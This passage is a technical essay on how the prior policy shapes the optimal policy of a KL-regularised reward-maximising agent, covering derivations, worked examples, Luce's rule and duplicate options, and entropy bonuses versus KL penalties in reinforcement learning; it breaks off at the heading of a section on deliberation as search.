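# How the prior policy shapes the optimal policy of a KL-regularised reward-maximising agent

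## The objective, its solution and the part the prior plays

A KL-regularised agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from its prior policy, a probability distribution over actions supplied in advance. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The set-up comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, though economists, psychologists and control engineers use the same mathematics. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, list recommender systems and the fine-tuning of large language models among its current uses.

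The agent's objective depends on both the reward and the prior, so two agents with identical rewards can behave quite differently if their priors differ. An agent with a poor prior can take a low-reward action most of the time and still be optimal under its own objective. A few lines of algebra give the prior's exact effect in a given case, but they don't determine where a prior should come from or whether any prior could count as neutral.

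### Terms and objective

Suppose first that the agent faces one situation and a finite list of actions. A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, which here amounts to a single list of probabilities π(a). Each action a earns a reward r(a). The prior policy, π0, is the list of probabilities from which the agent pays to depart; papers also call it the reference, base, default or anchor policy. The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average, under π, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

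KL(π||π0) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π0(a) )

The KL divergence between the agent's policy and the prior is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the agent always takes an action that has probability 1/100 under the prior, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If that action has probability 1/3 under the prior, the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats.

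The agent then looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π||π0)

The first term is expected reward. The penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence from the prior. As β increases, the prior influences the optimal policy more and reward influences it less. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) uses the penalty to represent the resources needed to process information, while people who fine-tune a trained model mostly use it to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

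The support of a distribution is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. A policy that gives any probability to an action outside the prior's support has infinite divergence and therefore, as Ji and colleagues note, a score of minus infinity.

### Deriving the optimal policy

There are two common routes to the solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes the textbook one, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the condition that probabilities sum to one. Add λ(Σ π(a) − 1) to the objective, differentiate with respect to each π(a), and set the result to zero:

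r(a) − β( log(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(a) = log π0(a) + r(a)/β + c, where c is the same for every action. Exponentiate both sides, choose c so that the probabilities sum to one, and the optimal policy is

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(b) exp(r(b)/β)

So the agent takes the prior, multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and rescales.

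The second route is shorter and tells us more. Solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β log Z, and put that back into the objective. The terms in π0 cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result this way, and Zhang (2026) states the identity as a lemma in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, π* is the unique maximiser. The highest score the regularised agent can reach is β log Z, called the soft value. Any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*. Maximising regularised reward is therefore equivalent to matching a target distribution that depends partly on the prior.

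### Three actions and two priors

Suppose an agent can take one of three actions, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 3. Without a KL penalty, it would always take C. Now consider two regularised agents, one with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability, and one with a prior that gives 0.90 to A, 0.09 to B and 0.01 to C. The second prior ranks the actions in the reverse order of their rewards.

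| Prior on A, B, C | β | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Expected reward | Divergence (nats) | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 2.58 | 0.27 | 2.31 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 1.32 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 1.83 | 0.92 | 1.37 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 2.81 | 3.67 | 1.89 |

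At β = 1, the first agent takes C about two times in three. The second agent has the same rewards and penalty strength, and its policy is optimal, but it takes the worst action nearly three times in four. On the objective it maximises, copying the prior exactly would score 1.11 and always taking C would score 3 − 4.61 = −1.61, both below the optimum of 1.20.

Lowering β changes this. C overtakes A when 0.01 exp(3/β) exceeds 0.90 exp(1/β). This requires exp(2/β) to exceed 90, so β must be below 2/ln 90, about 0.44. Near that value, A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, and by β = 0.25 C has about 84% of the probability. B is never the most probable, because it passes A only when β is below 1/ln 10, about 0.43, and by then C is already ahead of both.

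### Odds, ties and support

The normalising constant Z drops out of any comparison between two actions. Taking log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities, gives

log( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = log( π0(a)/π0(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

The optimal policy ranks actions by their reward plus β times the log of their prior probability. An action that the prior makes k times rarer than another therefore needs β ln k more reward to become equally likely. That is 6.9β for k = 1,000 and 13.8β, only twice as much, for k = 1,000,000. When β is small, a small difference in reward can therefore overcome a very unfavourable prior. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at a penalty strength such as 0.001 the optimal policy effectively gives a single answer.

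When two actions earn the same reward, lowering β does not change their relative odds. If B in the example also earned 3, B and C would stay at their prior odds of nine to one for any β, and the policy would tend to 0.90 for B and 0.10 for C as β goes to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this point because many training schemes for language models give every correct answer the same reward, so the prior alone determines how often one correct answer appears relative to another. In such cases, the limit is the prior with incorrect answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. A real model has to reach that target by training, however. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that a model whose parameters cannot represent this filtered prior will, under a small β, drift towards a handful of valid outputs instead.

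An action with zero prior probability stays at zero, because the optimal policy multiplies the prior by an exponential of the reward. Every action inside the prior's support keeps some probability as long as β is above zero and rewards are finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes this second fact to show that a full-support prior protects an agent from collapsing onto a few actions. The theorem is correct, but the protection is weak. In the three-action example at β = 0.05, the probability of A is below one in a quadrillion, so in practice A would never be sampled.

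The support rule needs more care with continuous actions, because a prior may spread over a whole interval and still give zero probability to each point in it. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the action is any number from 0 to 1, the prior is uniform, and the reward is 1 at exactly one half and 0 everywhere else. The best attainable reward is 1, but the regularised agent gets 0 at every β because its prior gives zero probability to the one rewarded action. They use the term reference-optimality for the most an agent can reach under a given prior as the penalty vanishes, which can be less than ordinary optimality. The two are equal when there are finitely many actions and the prior gives each of them positive probability.

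As β grows without limit, the optimal policy tends to the prior. As β falls to zero, the prior matters only through its support, which limits the actions the policy can take, and through how it divides probability among actions tied for the highest reward.

Results about KL regularisation, including those above, depend on the direction of the divergence. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimal policy when the two distributions are swapped, so that the penalty is β times KL(π0||π). The optimum is then βπ0(a)/(λ − r(a)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and it contains no exponential. With the skewed prior and β = 1, it gives about 0.45 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.47 for C, so C has nearly eight times the probability it had before. The support rule also changes, because the swapped penalty is infinite if the agent drops an action the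 prior uses, but adding an action the prior does not use incurs no penalty. Everything that follows concerns KL(π||π0).

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior probability is proportional to a prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence. The exponentiated reward takes the place of the likelihood. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) treats the exponentiated reward as an actual probability. He adds a binary variable for whether a step was optimal, sets the probability that it was to the exponential of the reward, and infers which actions are likely given that the step was optimal. He grants that this choice may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary". The construction also requires rewards no greater than zero, because a probability can't exceed one, but *A Survey of Reinforcement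 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that subtracting a constant from any bounded reward meets this condition without changing the optimal policy.

Subtracting 3 from each reward in the example makes the evidence terms at β = 1 equal to 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. The agent can then sample exactly from π* by drawing an action from the prior, accepting it with probability equal to its evidence term, and drawing again after each rejection. This takes two draws on average with the uniform prior and about six with the skewed prior. At β = 0.25, it takes roughly three and 84 draws, respectively. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) bases its account of a limited decision maker on a procedure of this kind, in which the distribution that supplies the candidates represents what the agent already knows about which choices are good.

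Tomasz Korbak and colleagues have applied the Bayesian interpretation to the tuning of language models, but the mathematics does not establish that the prior policy expresses beliefs or that reward is evidence. In statistics, a prior expresses beliefs about what is true, and the data determine how strongly the evidence counts. Here nobody has observed anything, and the designer sets the strength of the "evidence" by choosing β. One unit of reward counts as a likelihood ratio of 2.7 at β = 1 and of 55 at β = 0.25. A prior policy may record expert judgement, habit, or merely the way somebody wrote down the list of actions, so whether it should be treated as knowledge depends on where it came from.

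### A penalty or a budget

Some methods limit the divergence directly instead of penalising it. The agent maximises expected reward subject to KL(π||π0) ≤ c, where c is the limit in nats. Ortega and Braun set up their two-stage decision problem with bounds of this sort, and the penalty strengths are the Lagrange multipliers for those bounds. When the constraint binds, the solution has the same exponential form as before, but β is calculated rather than chosen in advance.

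A fixed penalty and a fixed budget are interchangeable only for a single fixed problem. With the skewed prior, a budget of 0.12 nats gives a multiplier of about 1 and hence the policy in the second row of the table. If the rewards double to 2, 4 and 6, the agent with a fixed penalty of 1 behaves as if β had been halved, so its probability of A drops from 0.74 to 0.43 and its divergence rises from 0.12 to 0.92 nats. The agent with the budget keeps the same policy, because its multiplier also doubles and cancels the change. If the rewards shrink to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the first agent stays almost exactly at the prior because there is hardly anything to gain, while the second still uses its whole budget for the same tiny gain.

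A penalty lets the agent move further from the prior when more reward is at stake, whereas a budget caps the divergence regardless of the reward. Which policies a given budget allows still depends on the prior. An agent with the skewed prior needs 4.6 nats to take C every time, while one with the uniform prior needs 1.1. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division in control engineering, where one family of methods presets the multiplier and another solves for the multiplier that matches a preset divergence.

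### Trading prior for reward

Prior and reward enter the optimal policy only through the product π0(a) exp(r(a)/β), and there is more than one way to split a product. Let μ be any other prior with the same support as π0. Then

π0(a) exp( r(a)/β ) = μ(a) exp( [ r(a) + β log(π0(a)/μ(a)) ]/β )

An agent with prior π0 and reward r has the same optimal policy as an agent with prior μ and reward r + β log(π0/μ). π0 and μ must have the same support because otherwise the added term would be infinite for some action.

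At β = 1, an agent with the uniform prior and rewards of about 1.99, 0.69 and −0.51 for A, B and C has the same policy as the agent with the skewed prior and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Both take A, B and C with probabilities 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. An observer who watched either agent at β = 1 could not tell whether it gets the most reward from C but has a prior that strongly favours A, or has a uniform prior and gets the most reward from A. Ortega and colleagues note more generally, in a footnote, that for any policy one can construct an objective that the policy optimises.

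Levine uses the exchange to assume a uniform prior throughout his tutorial, arguing that any other prior can be moved into the reward without loss of generality. This is right for a fixed β, but the adjusted reward depends on β, so it has to change whenever β does. GX-Chen and colleagues use the exchange to design rewards. They raise the reward of good answers that have low probability under the prior, by just enough to cancel the prior's preference among the good answers.

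In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study a prior that comes from earlier training. Expanding the KL term gives a bonus of β log π0, which favours actions the prior makes likely, and a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the agent's own choices are. If the prior is the optimal entropy-regularised policy for an earlier reward, at the same β, then β log π0 stands in for that reward. The new agent in effect maximises the sum of the old and new rewards, without needing to be given the old one.

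Their experiments with simulated bodies gave mixed support for this. They trained a policy on a basic task, used it as the prior, and then trained a new policy on an add-on reward alone with the KL penalty. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the new policy scored 5,419 on both rewards together, against 5,556 for a policy trained directly on the sum. In the four-legged Ant, it scored 4,019, below the prior's own 4,875, and its reward on the basic task fell from 4,581 to 369. Scores in Ant varied widely, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance, but such a large loss on the basic task is hard to attribute to noise. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the assumptions, since a trained policy is seldom exactly optimal and its probabilities need not reflect the old reward at the required scale.

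Observing the same agent at more than one β can separate prior from reward. The log-odds of C against A are linear in 1/β, with a slope equal to the reward difference and an intercept equal to the prior log-odds. The agent with the skewed prior has an intercept of −4.5 and a slope of 2, while the matching agent with a uniform prior has an intercept of 0 and a slope of −2.5. The lines cross at β = 1, where the two agents are indistinguishable. At β = 0.25, the first agent takes C 84% of the time and the second takes A more than 99% of the time.

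Experimenters can't set β directly in real subjects, but a time limit may have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016), people solved combinatorial puzzles under varying time pressure. The researchers fitted a model of this kind, which split the choice probabilities into a resource parameter and a set of utilities, and found that it captured the gradual shift in choices as time pressure increased. The method assumes that less time changes only β. If hurry also changes what people want, or which habit they fall back on, the straight-line relationship no longer holds and the observer can't use it to separate the prior from the rewards. The observer also needs to know at least the ratio between two penalty strengths to recover the prior, and can then recover the rewards only in units of β and up to a constant.

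### Many steps

Most agents act repeatedly, and an action now affects which situations come later. The agent then maximises the sum of rewards over time, less β times the divergence from the prior at each step, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later terms. The solution keeps its form, except that long-run value replaces immediate reward. Write V(s) for the soft value of situation s and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a there. Then

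Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β )

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp( [Q(s,a) − V(s)]/β )

where s′ is the next situation and the expectation runs over whatever chance is involved in reaching it. With a fixed horizon the agent starts from the last step and works backwards. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy in this form with β set to 1, and note that a uniform prior turns the penalty into the entropy bonus common in reinforcement learning. When β goes to zero the log-sum becomes a plain maximum over the actions in the prior's support, and the recursion becomes the Bellman equation of ordinary dynamic programming. Economists know V from another direction: *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies the soft value function with Daniel McFadden's social surplus function,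 from the theory of discrete choice.

The expectation in the first line is easy to get wrong. Applying the Bayesian reading to whole histories, by conditioning on success at every step, gives chance events the same exponential weighting as the agent's own actions. Levine warns that this produces a risk-seeking agent. Suppose that at β = 1 a safe action leads to a situation worth 1, and a gamble leads to one worth 4 with probability 0.1 and to one worth −1 otherwise. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average, but the log of the average exponential is 1.76. An agent that uses the second value prefers the gamble, as if it could control the outcome. Averaging V in the ordinary way removes the error. Bhole and colleagues put the two cases in one framework by giving the agent's actions and the chance events separate penalty weights.

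Having many steps also makes it harder to infer reward from behaviour. In the one-step problem, with the prior and β known, the policy determines the rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that with many steps, even when β and the discount are known, for any value function the observer picks there is exactly one reward that produces both that function and the observed policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes how different rewards can produce the same policy, although each reward determines a single policy. Observing optimal behaviour for the same reward in two environments whose dynamics differ enough can determine the reward up to a constant, under conditions that *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*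 (2022) examines.

The rule about ties also needs amending, since the prior at later steps now affects the choice at earlier ones. For example, an agent goes left or right and then acts once more, with a uniform prior at each step and no discounting. After going left, both available actions give a reward of 1. After going right, one gives 1 and the other gives 0. The agent can be sure of earning 1 either way, but as β goes to zero it goes left two times in three, rather than half the time as the one-step rule would predict from the prior's equal odds. This is because after going right it must depart from its prior to avoid the bad action, which incurs a KL penalty of β ln 2. The penalty vanishes as β does, but it is divided by β in the exponent, so the odds stay at two to one. Counting routes gives the same answer, since three of the four routes earn 1 and two of those three go left.

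Jhaveri and colleagues prove the general version for finite problems: as β goes to zero, the policy tends to whichever reward-maximising policy has the least total divergence from the prior. In their three-state demonstration, with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent settled on one of two equally good actions in the first state. They recover an even split between the two by computing the values with a second, much smaller penalty strength and using the original β only to turn those values into probabilities. In each state, the resulting policy tends to the prior restricted to the best actions. However, at any given β, the policy is no longer optimal for the regularised objective.

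## Buses and mazes: why equal probabilities are not neutral

A designer with no view about how an agent should behave might give every action the same prior probability. This uniform prior is still an assumption, even though it doesn't appear in the formula for the optimal policy, which is then proportional to exp(r(a)/β). Choice theorists had found the problem with treating equal probabilities as neutral by 1960, in a debate about how people choose.

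### Luce's rule and the second bus

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a model in which each option has a positive weight and a person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Luce derived the model from an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that the axiom makes ratios of choice probabilities independent of the choice set. For example, someone who picks coffee twice as often as tea must still do so after juice is added to the menu. With weights of exp(r(a)/β), Luce's rule is exactly the optimal policy under a uniform prior, and economists call it the logit model.

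The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960. In one version of his example, a commuter finds the bus and the train equally good and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical to the first except for its colour. Luce's rule gives all three options the same weight, so each gets a probability of 1/3, and the train loses a third of its riders. It seems more sensible for the train to keep its half and for the buses to share the other half, at 1/4 each. *Debreu's choice model*, an article in *Theory and Decision*, describes the same sensible pattern.

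Debreu's own example, in a 1960 review of Luce's book, used recordings rather than buses, one of a Debussy quartet and two of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. Suppose the quartet has a weight of 3 and each recording of the symphony a weight of 2. A listener then picks Debussy three times in five against either Beethoven recording alone, but only three times in seven against both, so adding a near-duplicate recording makes the listener more likely to pick Beethoven than Debussy.

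Different weights would not help, because if one bus and the train are equally likely when they are the only options, the axiom keeps them equally likely on any longer menu. A KL-regularised agent has the same problem whenever its prior on a short menu comes from removing options from a longer menu and rescaling the rest, as uniform priors do. A prior of 1/4 on each bus and 1/2 on the train does not reduce to the right two-option prior in this way. Removing one bus and rescaling gives the other bus 1/3 and the train 2/3, when each should get 1/2. To get sensible answers on both menus, whoever writes the prior has to notice that the two buses count as one option for this purpose.

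Transport modellers do this by hand. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, presents a model that relaxes the independence assumption by grouping similar options, such as the two buses, in a "nest". Theorists have studied the problem too. He and Natenzon (2024) write that the axiomatic literature on random choice has largely been about the shortcomings of logit, and Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, still includes a section on the two buses.

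### What a duplicate is worth

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a list has N entries, of which n are copies of one option with reward r. A uniform prior gives each entry 1/N, so before rescaling the copies together have a weight of

n × (1/N) exp(r/β) = (1/N) exp( (r + β log n)/β )

Listing an option n times has the same effect as listing it once and raising its reward by β log n, because both give the option the same total weight.

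Adding a second copy of an option raises its odds as much as increasing its reward by 0.69β. At β = 0.1, it takes about 22,000 copies to offset one unit of reward, so a few accidental duplicates do little harm when rewards differ and β is small. When rewards are tied, the number of copies alone determines the odds, so the commuter takes a bus two times in three whether β is 10 or 0.001.

Duplicates can also reproduce any prior whose probabilities are fractions of whole numbers, and approximate any other. If a list of 100 entries contains A 90 times, B nine times and C once, the uniform prior over that list is the skewed prior from the earlier three-action example. We therefore can't infer anything about behaviour from a prior being uniform unless we also know the list.

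A defender of Luce's rule could reply that an extra option sometimes deserves its bonus. In one standard derivation of logit, each option's appeal is raised or lowered by an independent random shock from an extreme-value distribution, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, explain that each added option is another chance of a good draw. With n equally good options, the expected value of the best draw is exactly β log n higher than with a single option. This bonus is reasonable if the second bus leaves twenty minutes after the first, since the later bus will suit the commuter better on some mornings.

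Fudenberg and Strzalecki mention an exception for perfectly correlated shocks, and buses that differ only in colour seem to fit it. A commuter who doesn't want to take a bus this morning won't want either one. So whether the β log n bonus is right depends on facts about the options that a list of their names doesn't include.

### A maze with many ways to go right

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze in which duplicate actions harm the agent at every step. The maze has four rooms, and the agent starts in the bottom right corner with the goal in the top left. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and an episode ends there or after 100 steps. The agent can go up, left, down or right, but the action list contains "Right" n times.

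Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of the agent's choices. As n increased, an agent trained with SAC stopped reaching the goal and wandered near its starting point. With 35 copies of "Right" there are 38 actions, so choosing uniformly means going right 92% of the time and left less than 3%.

In a single choice, 35 copies have the same effect as only 3.6β of extra reward, but the effect compounds over a long walk. If moves are deterministic and rewards are not discounted, the optimal policy weights each complete path by its prior probability times exp(total reward/β), so its odds of reaching the goal are the prior's odds times exp(1/β). Suppose the agent is in a straight corridor instead of the maze, with walls that block moves up and down, the goal ten cells to the left, and 100 steps to reach it. With one "Right" on the list,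 an agent that follows the uniform prior reaches the goal about 28% of the time, and a β of about 1 is enough to raise that to one half. With 35 copies, it reaches the goal less than once in ten trillion attempts, and β must fall to about 0.03 to raise that to one half.

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* remedies this by measuring entropy over next states instead of actions. Its simplest example restates the bus problem with three actions, two of which lead to the same state. The usual bonus for an action is −log π(a|s). Baram and colleagues replace π(a|s) with the total probability of all the actions that lead to the same next state. If the agent picks each action a third of the time, each duplicate now earns a bonus of 0.41 and the third action earns 1.10. The agent gains by moving probability to the third action until that action has probability one half. How the duplicates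 divide the other half doesn't affect the expected bonus.

When each move has only one possible result, the new bonus is the ordinary entropy bonus with duplicate actions merged. The algorithm has to find these duplicates itself, so Baram and colleagues train a network to predict which action led from one state to the next. If several actions could have caused the transition, they are duplicates. When chance affects the result of a move, next-state entropy also includes the environment's randomness. Baram and colleagues leave this part out because a controller has no reason to seek noise.

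The modified agent reached the goal. The Atari experiments created duplicates less directly, by letting the agent choose two moves at a time, which turned four actions into 16 in Breakout and six into 36 in several other games. In various games an ordinary learner gained nothing from the extra actions, while one that pooled actions with the same result did better. With simulated robots, the correction helped a good deal when reward came only after the robot had covered a certain distance, but made little difference when reward came at every step. This is roughly what we would expect from the β log n rule, since a bonus of this size matters most where the reward gives no guidance.

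### Entropy bonus and KL penalty

SAC pays a bonus for entropy and has no explicit prior. Its objective is nonetheless very close to a KL penalty with a uniform prior. Write |A| for the number of actions, u for the uniform distribution and H(π) for the entropy of the agent's policy. Then

KL(π||u) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) |A| ) = log|A| − H(π)

so that

expected reward + β H(π) = expected reward − β KL(π||u) + β log|A|

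Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, note that a uniform reference policy reproduces the entropy bonus "up to a constant". In a single choice, the constant has no effect on the optimal policy. But over many steps, an agent with an entropy bonus collects β log|A(s)| more in every state s it visits than an agent with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, where |A(s)| is the number of actions available in s. This gives it an incentive to visit states with many actions and to prolong the episode.

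Fudenberg and Strzalecki study the first of these incentives. A parameter in their model sets how heavily a menu's size counts against it. At zero, the agent receives an entropy bonus, the version empirical economists mostly use. At one, it receives a KL penalty for diverging from the uniform policy. When there is only one decision, the agent makes the same choices in both versions.

The entropy and KL versions differ when a student chooses between college and work. Suppose work leads to one job and college to a choice of two, all three jobs are equally good, and college and work are equally pleasant in the meantime. If β = 1 and the student hardly discounts the future, the student goes to college two times in three under the entropy version, because a choice of two jobs is worth log 2 more than a single job. Debreu's second bus has the same effect, but here the extra option comes one step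 later. Under the KL version, the student goes to college half the time.

The KL version is still not neutral about menus, because it penalises those that contain options worse than the rest. The table gives the odds that an agent chooses the menu in the first column over a single option worth 1, with a small β and no discounting.

| Menu at the next step | With entropy bonus | With KL penalty from uniform |
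|---|---|---|
| One option worth 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Two options worth 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| One option worth 1 and one worth 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

An agent that only maximised reward would be indifferent in every row. With an entropy bonus, duplicating an option raises the menu's value, while adding a useless option has no effect. Under a KL penalty, a duplicate has no effect, but a useless option lowers the menu's value because the agent incurs a penalty for avoiding it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki also find that the agent with the entropy bonus prefers to choose early, because it benefits from choosing and is impatient. The agent with the KL penalty prefers to choose later, unless it would pick all the options equally often, in which case it is indifferent to timing.

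The incentive to prolong an episode has caused trouble in practice. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates this with a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number from −1 to 1, and anything below 0.8 moves it left. Choosing uniformly has an entropy of log 2, so at β = 0.2 the agent receives an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, more than the 0.05 it loses. It therefore has no reason to finish, and SAC made hardly any progress in training at this setting.

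With the same β and rewards, a KL penalty from the uniform prior gives quite a different result. Solving the recursion for V and Q, with no discounting or time limit, shows that the agent moves right with probability 0.30 at the first node and 0.82, 0.93 and 0.94 at the next three. It finishes in about eight steps on average. The first probability is low because the task codes nine tenths of the action range as "left", so the uniform prior moves right only one time in ten.

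Yu and colleagues saw the same thing in a two-legged robot that receives reward for walking forward and loses 100 if it falls. At one stage of training, the robot did the splits and stayed there, collecting the entropy bonus until time ran out. Schulman and colleagues report that the constant also made a large difference in Atari games, because a steady positive bonus encourages longer episodes.

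When Yu and colleagues changed the chain so that reaching the last node no longer ended the episode, SAC did as well as versions without the bonus. This fits the algebra, because a constant added at every step of an endless episode cannot favour one policy over another. But the constant doesn't explain why SAC also did badly on two robot-arm tasks that have no natural end. Subtracting the bonus's running average largely fixed the problem on a pushing task, but only partly on a task where the arm has to pick up an object. On the pick-up task, leaving entropy out of the estimates of long-run value altogether worked best. On four standard running and hopping tasks, the choice of version made little difference.

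The four-room maze probably combines both effects, the pull to the right and the incentive to delay reaching the goal. Its episodes end at the goal, and with 38 actions a uniformly random agent earns 3.6β per step. At β = 0.01, that is about 3.6 over 100 steps before discounting, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Merging the duplicates leaves at most four results per move, which lowers the total to about 1.4. Because merging weakens both effects, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the original failure.

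### Continuous actions

With continuous actions there are no entries to count, and the prior depends on the scale used to measure the action. The entropy bonus depends even on the units. In the five-node chain, a uniform choice between −1 and 1 received a bonus of 0.14 per step. Rescaling the same control to run from 0 to 0.5 would change the entropy to log 0.5, and the agent would lose 0.14 per step for the same moves. Yu and colleagues point out in a footnote that negative entropy can make an agent end an episode sooner than it should.

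This kind of rescaling does not change a KL penalty. Compressing the range by a factor of four multiplies both the agent's probability density and the prior's by four, so the ratio inside the logarithm stays the same. The same holds for any smooth one-to-one relabelling, provided that the designer transforms the prior along with the policy. If the designer instead chooses a uniform prior on the new scale, the agent has a different prior.

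Let x be a vehicle's kinetic energy as a fraction of its maximum, so that √x is its speed as a fraction of top speed. A uniform prior on x gives x < 0.25 a probability of 0.25. A uniform prior on speed gives it a probability of 0.5, because a quarter of the maximum energy corresponds to half the top speed. Both priors cover every possible action.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when x is above 0.25 and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, it stays below 0.25 about 11% of the time with the prior that is uniform over energy, and 27% of the time with the prior that is uniform over speed. Switching from the energy prior to the speed prior is equivalent to adding −β log(2√x) to the reward, which favours slow driving. Dividing the control into a hundred equal steps would produce the same bias through duplicates, because the slow region would contain 25 steps on the energy scale and 50 on the speed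 scale.

### Counting outcomes instead of actions

A natural reply is that the priors in all these examples are uniform over the wrong things. They should be uniform over outcomes, so that neither a second name for the same move nor a change of scale would matter. Baram and colleagues take this view for next states, and it solves their maze. It also gives the commuter the right answer if travelling by bus is one outcome and travelling by train is another.

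But someone still has to decide which outcomes count as the same. A ride on a red bus and a ride on a blue bus are different events, and we merge them because we judge that colour doesn't matter to a commuter. It might matter a great deal to someone photographing buses. We can't use reward to decide either, because a rule that merged all outcomes with equal reward would merge the two buses with the train as well.

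Even in a small maze, a prior could be uniform over the four directions, over the cells the agent might enter next, or over the cells it occupies in the long run, and these choices give different priors. For example, over a long walk, an agent that enters each neighbouring cell with equal probability will spend twice as much time in an open cell with four neighbours as in a corner with two. Baram and colleagues describe next-state entropy as a short-sighted proxy for entropy over all the states the agent visits, which is harder to estimate.

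The problem is worse when states are continuous, because two slightly different pushes on a robot's leg almost never leave it in exactly the same position. Someone must decide how close two results have to be to count as one, which again means choosing a scale. Baram and colleagues note that methods for maximising state entropy that ignore the geometry of states are theoretically justified only when states are discrete. One of their own algorithms treats an action as a duplicate when its estimated probability, given the observed move, exceeds a threshold set by the user.

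Counting outcomes is still often an improvement, since a designer usually knows more about which results matter than about how many names each one has, and can put that knowledge into the prior. In Matějka and McKay's model, too, the decision maker ignores a duplicate only because they know beforehand that it has the same payoff. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, accept the usual motives for an entropy bonus, such as better exploration, but call the choice of a uniform policy as the target "less obvious", particularly when there are many actions or each action has many dimensions.

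Symmetry justifies giving two actions equal prior probabilities if swapping them leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. The two buses meet this condition, so they should get equal probabilities. But swapping a bus with the train changes which option has a near-twin, so symmetry does not determine whether the train should get a third, a half or something else.

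## Costly information: a decision maker who chooses the prior

Symmetry leaves the prior undetermined, but we may learn more about it from the reason for having a penalty. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) treat the KL penalty as the cost of deliberation. In their example, an antelope fleeing a predator would probably be eaten before it could compare every possible path. It therefore starts with a prior tendency to run one way or another, and deliberation shifts its choice probabilities at a cost of β per nat. If deliberation is costly, some priors are better than others because they need less correction.

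### Deliberation as search

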